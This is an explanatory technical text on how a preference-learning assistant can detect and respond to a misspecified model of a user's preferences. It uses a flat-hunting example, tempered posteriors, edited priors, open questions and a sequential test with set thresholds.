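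Their rule multiplies three scores:

score(x) = EIG(x) · (1 − c·D(x)/D₀) · S(x)

D₀ is the distance between the queries asked so far and the target decisions, and D(x) is the distance after adding x. The designer sets c. At c = 0.5, a query's EIG is multiplied by 0.6 if the query reduces the distance by 20%, and by 0.4 if it increases the distance by 20%.

The last score, S(x), would ideally use the best-fitting hypothesis, but that is unknown. Tang and colleagues instead train a second predictor to fit the answers so far while disagreeing with the first. S(x) is higher where the two predictors disagree more. This measure is indirect because the size of a disagreement doesn't show whether the errors point in the same direction.

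In a test that fitted a straight line to data from a quadratic curve, the full rule had the lowest error. A version without S(x) came second, ahead of EIG and random selection. Replacing the stand-in with the true best-fitting line made little difference. The full rule also had the lowest error in locating a sound source and timing blood samples. The straight-line test is better evidence for preference elicitation than the maximin tests in one respect, because its model has the wrong structure, not just the wrong noise.

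All three tasks involve predicting numbers, however. If the predictors give choice probabilities, they can't disagree by more than 1. With the smoothing that Tang and colleagues used and a disagreement threshold of zero, S(x) would then range only from 0.5 to 0.73 and would have little influence, so the designer would have to change the settings. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the settings interact and that choosing them automatically is an open problem.

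Neither robust rule is good for finding out what is wrong. If every θ gives the same answer probabilities for a question, I_α is zero for any α. Tang and colleagues' score is also zero, because the EIG is one of its factors. Under either rule, the system would therefore not ask the flat-hunter to choose between the quiet flat and the cheaper, closer one. The rules are better suited to a system that has already looked for an explanation, found none and must continue.

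### Learning less from each answer

A system can also change how much it learns from an answer. A tempered posterior raises each answer's probability to a power w, the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

p_w(θ|y,x) ∝ p(θ) · p(y|θ,x)^w

At w = 1 this is the ordinary update, and at w = 0 the answer has no effect. The maximin game leads to the same update, with α as the learning rate.

At w = 0.5, the flat-hunter's first choice of flat B multiplies the odds of θ = 0.3 against θ = 0.7 by 2.2 instead of about 5. The probability of her true weight falls from 0.20 to 0.13 instead of to 0.07. The entropy of the assistant's beliefs falls by 0.18 bits instead of 0.44.

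Slower learning also changes the next question. Because the beliefs are broader, repeating the first question has an EIG of 0.34 bits, compared with 0.24 after an ordinary update, so the system asks about basic trade-offs for longer before moving on to finer ones. The usual EIG formula also no longer matches what the system will learn. It gives the first question 0.44 bits, but a tempered update reduces the entropy by only 0.18 bits. A system that uses tempering has to calculate the expected reduction from the tempered posterior or use an objective designed for tempering, such as I_α.

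Tempering makes a wrong model less confident but doesn't correct it. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that more data generally can't fix a misspecified model. The width of the posterior also stops reflecting the real uncertainty, and lowering w widens the posterior. When the assistant kept asking about pairs in which the closer flat was on a busy road, the odds of θ = 0.3 against θ = 0.5 reached about 250 to 1 after 40 answers. At w = 0.5 they would be about 16 to 1, still favouring the same wrong value.

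Unlike a lower β, tempering leaves some contradictions visible. If the cheaper, closer flat has an 88% chance of being chosen under every θ, it has the same chance under any average of them, so the flat-hunter's choice of the quiet flat still has a surprise of 3.1 bits. Tempering does change the predictions on other questions, so the system should run its sequential test on a separate copy of the model that is updated on every answer at full weight. Otherwise the 5% limit on false alarms no longer applies.

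Jewson lists several ways to set w, including comparing the posterior with resampled data and choosing the value at which the posterior's intervals contain the truth at their stated rate. One person's 20 answers are too few to set w this way. A designer could instead calibrate w on earlier users, or use a value such as 0.5 as a temporary precaution. A single w also generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

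If the diagnosis is that her preferences have changed, the assistant can use a lower learning rate for older answers. Suppose each new answer multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9. An answer from ten questions ago then counts 35% as much as a new one, and the total weight never exceeds that of ten new answers. The assistant can then follow shifts in her priorities, but its estimate stays rough however long the session lasts.

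### Asking about what was poorly taught

Sometimes the system knows which part of the person's preferences it has learned badly. Merker and colleagues consider a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup past a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot forms beliefs about the person's preferences for both the laptop and people, but its belief about people is misleading. Ordinary active learning starts from these beliefs, so it has to use its first queries to correct the error.

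Their robot first finds the poorly taught features from the variation between demonstrations, as in their earlier work, and uses a language model to find features that are irrelevant to the task. It then keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, flattens the prior on the poorly taught ones, and pushes the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. It still picks queries by EIG, but most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, so it selects pairs of movements that differ in them.

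In the simulations, a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or a cup near a laptop. Each scene had four features that mattered and four distracting objects, and one or two of the features were poorly taught. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the edited prior did 13.0% better than the standard method after five queries and 11.3% better after ten. The often-quoted 30.8% gain is the largest single gap, which occurred in the stove scene after four queries. The benefit comes from the editing, because the same simplified prior without the edits did worse than the standard method.

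The diagnosis has to be right, because when the robot classified a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded good information and performed worse until new answers replaced that information.

In the simulations, the robot's explanations, in which it asks the person to concentrate on the features it is unsure about, helped at first. But when only one feature was poorly taught, performance later declined, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others. The flat-hunter's assistant would have the same problem if it asked her to consider only the street. She would keep choosing the quieter flat, and the assistant would never learn that she would pay about €470 a month for quiet. She has to consider rent and commuting again before the assistant can measure the trade-off.

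Twelve people then tried all four combinations of standard or edited prior, with or without explanations. They answered ten queries for each of two tasks. Editing the prior and adding explanations each significantly improved the learned preferences (p < 0.001 for both), and their combined effect was greater than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). Explanations made the queries easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reduced the perceived workload. But participants didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

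These results are strong for such a small study, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features and told participants what the robot should aim for. The study therefore tested the response to a correct diagnosis, not the diagnosis itself. The method still assumes a complete list of candidate features, so it would suit an assistant that has a weight for quiet but little evidence about it, and can't help one without that weight.

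### Asking an open question

Choices between two flats can show that the assistant's list of attributes is inadequate, but they can't identify the missing attribute. When the flat-hunter's choices keep contradicting every model, the assistant can ask why she picked the more expensive, more distant flat. She might say that it was quieter. That short answer is more useful than a long series of choices because it gives the assistant a hypothesis it didn't have.

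An open question works best immediately after a choice to which the model had assigned a low probability, while both flats are still on the screen. The assistant can then ask about that decision rather than her general preferences, and she doesn't have to remember why she made it. A robot can do something similar when β is low by asking for demonstrations that teach it a new feature.

Her explanation is a hypothesis, because she may give the first reason that comes to mind, or one that sounds sensible, and leave out others. The assistant should add a weight for quiet with a broad prior, then compare the larger model with the old one using the questions that best separate them. If she says "quiet" but always chooses a flat on a busy road over an otherwise equal quiet one, her explanation was wrong or incomplete.

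### Handing the decision back

An unresolved warning doesn't always matter. If the competing models all recommend the same flat, the assistant can stop asking. Suppose instead that they disagree about these three:

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | €1,000 | 40 minutes | Quiet |
| D | €1,200 | 20 minutes | Busy |
| E | €1,200 | 25 minutes | Quiet |

The model that omits quiet, with an estimate of θ = 0.35, recommends C, while a model with her true preferences recommends E. Taking C instead of E would be as bad for her as a €150 increase in her monthly rent.

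The assistant can show her C and E, explain that its recommendation depends on something it hasn't resolved, and let her choose. She only has to make one comparison. Her choice also helps distinguish the two models, because the probability that she chooses C is 82% under the first and 29% under the second. If both models are equally likely, her answer provides 0.22 bits about which one is right, more than any question in the earlier table.

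Deferring is less useful when there are hundreds of flats, or when the person came to the assistant because she finds the comparison difficult. It also has to come before an irreversible decision. A system that acts on its own, such as a robot carrying hot coffee past someone, may have to stop moving before it asks.

### A combined procedure

The procedure below links the alarm to the diagnosis and the next question. It combines the methods above but is not itself a published algorithm, and its numbers are only starting points. W is the running product from the sequential test, averaged over the rival models.

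```
Before the session:
    fix the rivals, the thresholds and all the rules below
    keep a test copy of the model that learns at full weight

For each question:
    if W < 3:
        usually ask the query with the highest EIG
        sometimes ask a random probe
    if W is 3 or more:
        count new answers at half weight in the working model
        alternate random probes with the queries
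            that best separate the possible causes

    record all predictions, get the answer, update W and the models

    if W is 20 or more, act on the most probable cause:
        noise or lapses:     re-estimate β and λ
        changed preferences: discount old answers
        known attribute:     add it with a broad prior, ask about it
        no cause fits:       ask an open question, add what she names
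        then restart W at 1 with the revised model

At the end:
    if the remaining models recommend different options, show both
```

Suppose a random probe asks the flat-hunter to choose between the quiet flat and the cheaper, closer one, and she picks the quiet flat. W rises to 4.2 against the model that includes quiet. When the assistant later repeats the question with the sides swapped, she picks the quiet flat again and W reaches 24. Quiet explains both answers better than lapses do, so the assistant adds a weight for it and starts offering quiet flats at higher rents.

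The designer has to fix these rules in advance for the 5% limit on false alarms to hold. Each restart also begins a new test with its own chance of a false alarm. Two tests with a threshold of 20 could together produce a false alarm up to 10% of the time. Raising both thresholds to 40 keeps the total to at most 5%.

### False alarms and missed errors

The two thresholds differ because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose the model is wrong for one person in ten, and the rival describes the error well. When W is 3, the chance that the model is wrong is 25%, so a diagnostic question is worth asking if missing an error is more than three times as bad as asking needlessly. When W is 20, the chance is 69%, so changing the model is worthwhile unless a needless change is more than 2.2 times as bad as keeping a wrong model.

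The earlier 20-answer test, in which the model predicted 0.9 and the truth was 0.7, shows how the threshold shifts the balance. Among 100 people, ten of whom the model fits badly, the average results would be:

| Threshold | Errors detected | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| W reaches 20 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| W reaches 9.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

With a lower threshold, the system detects less than one more error and raises 2.5 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if a false alarm leads to two extra questions and a missed error costs €150 a month, but not if the system responds to every alarm by discarding the person's earlier answers.

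A low threshold is therefore best for actions that the assistant can easily reverse, such as repeating a question or temporarily learning less. Even then, a correct model can reach W = 3 up to a third of the time, so many people whom the model fits well would answer a few unnecessary questions. Adding an attribute needs stronger evidence, because the new weight may fit a couple of slips, and the assistant then has to ask more questions to learn that the person doesn't care about that attribute.
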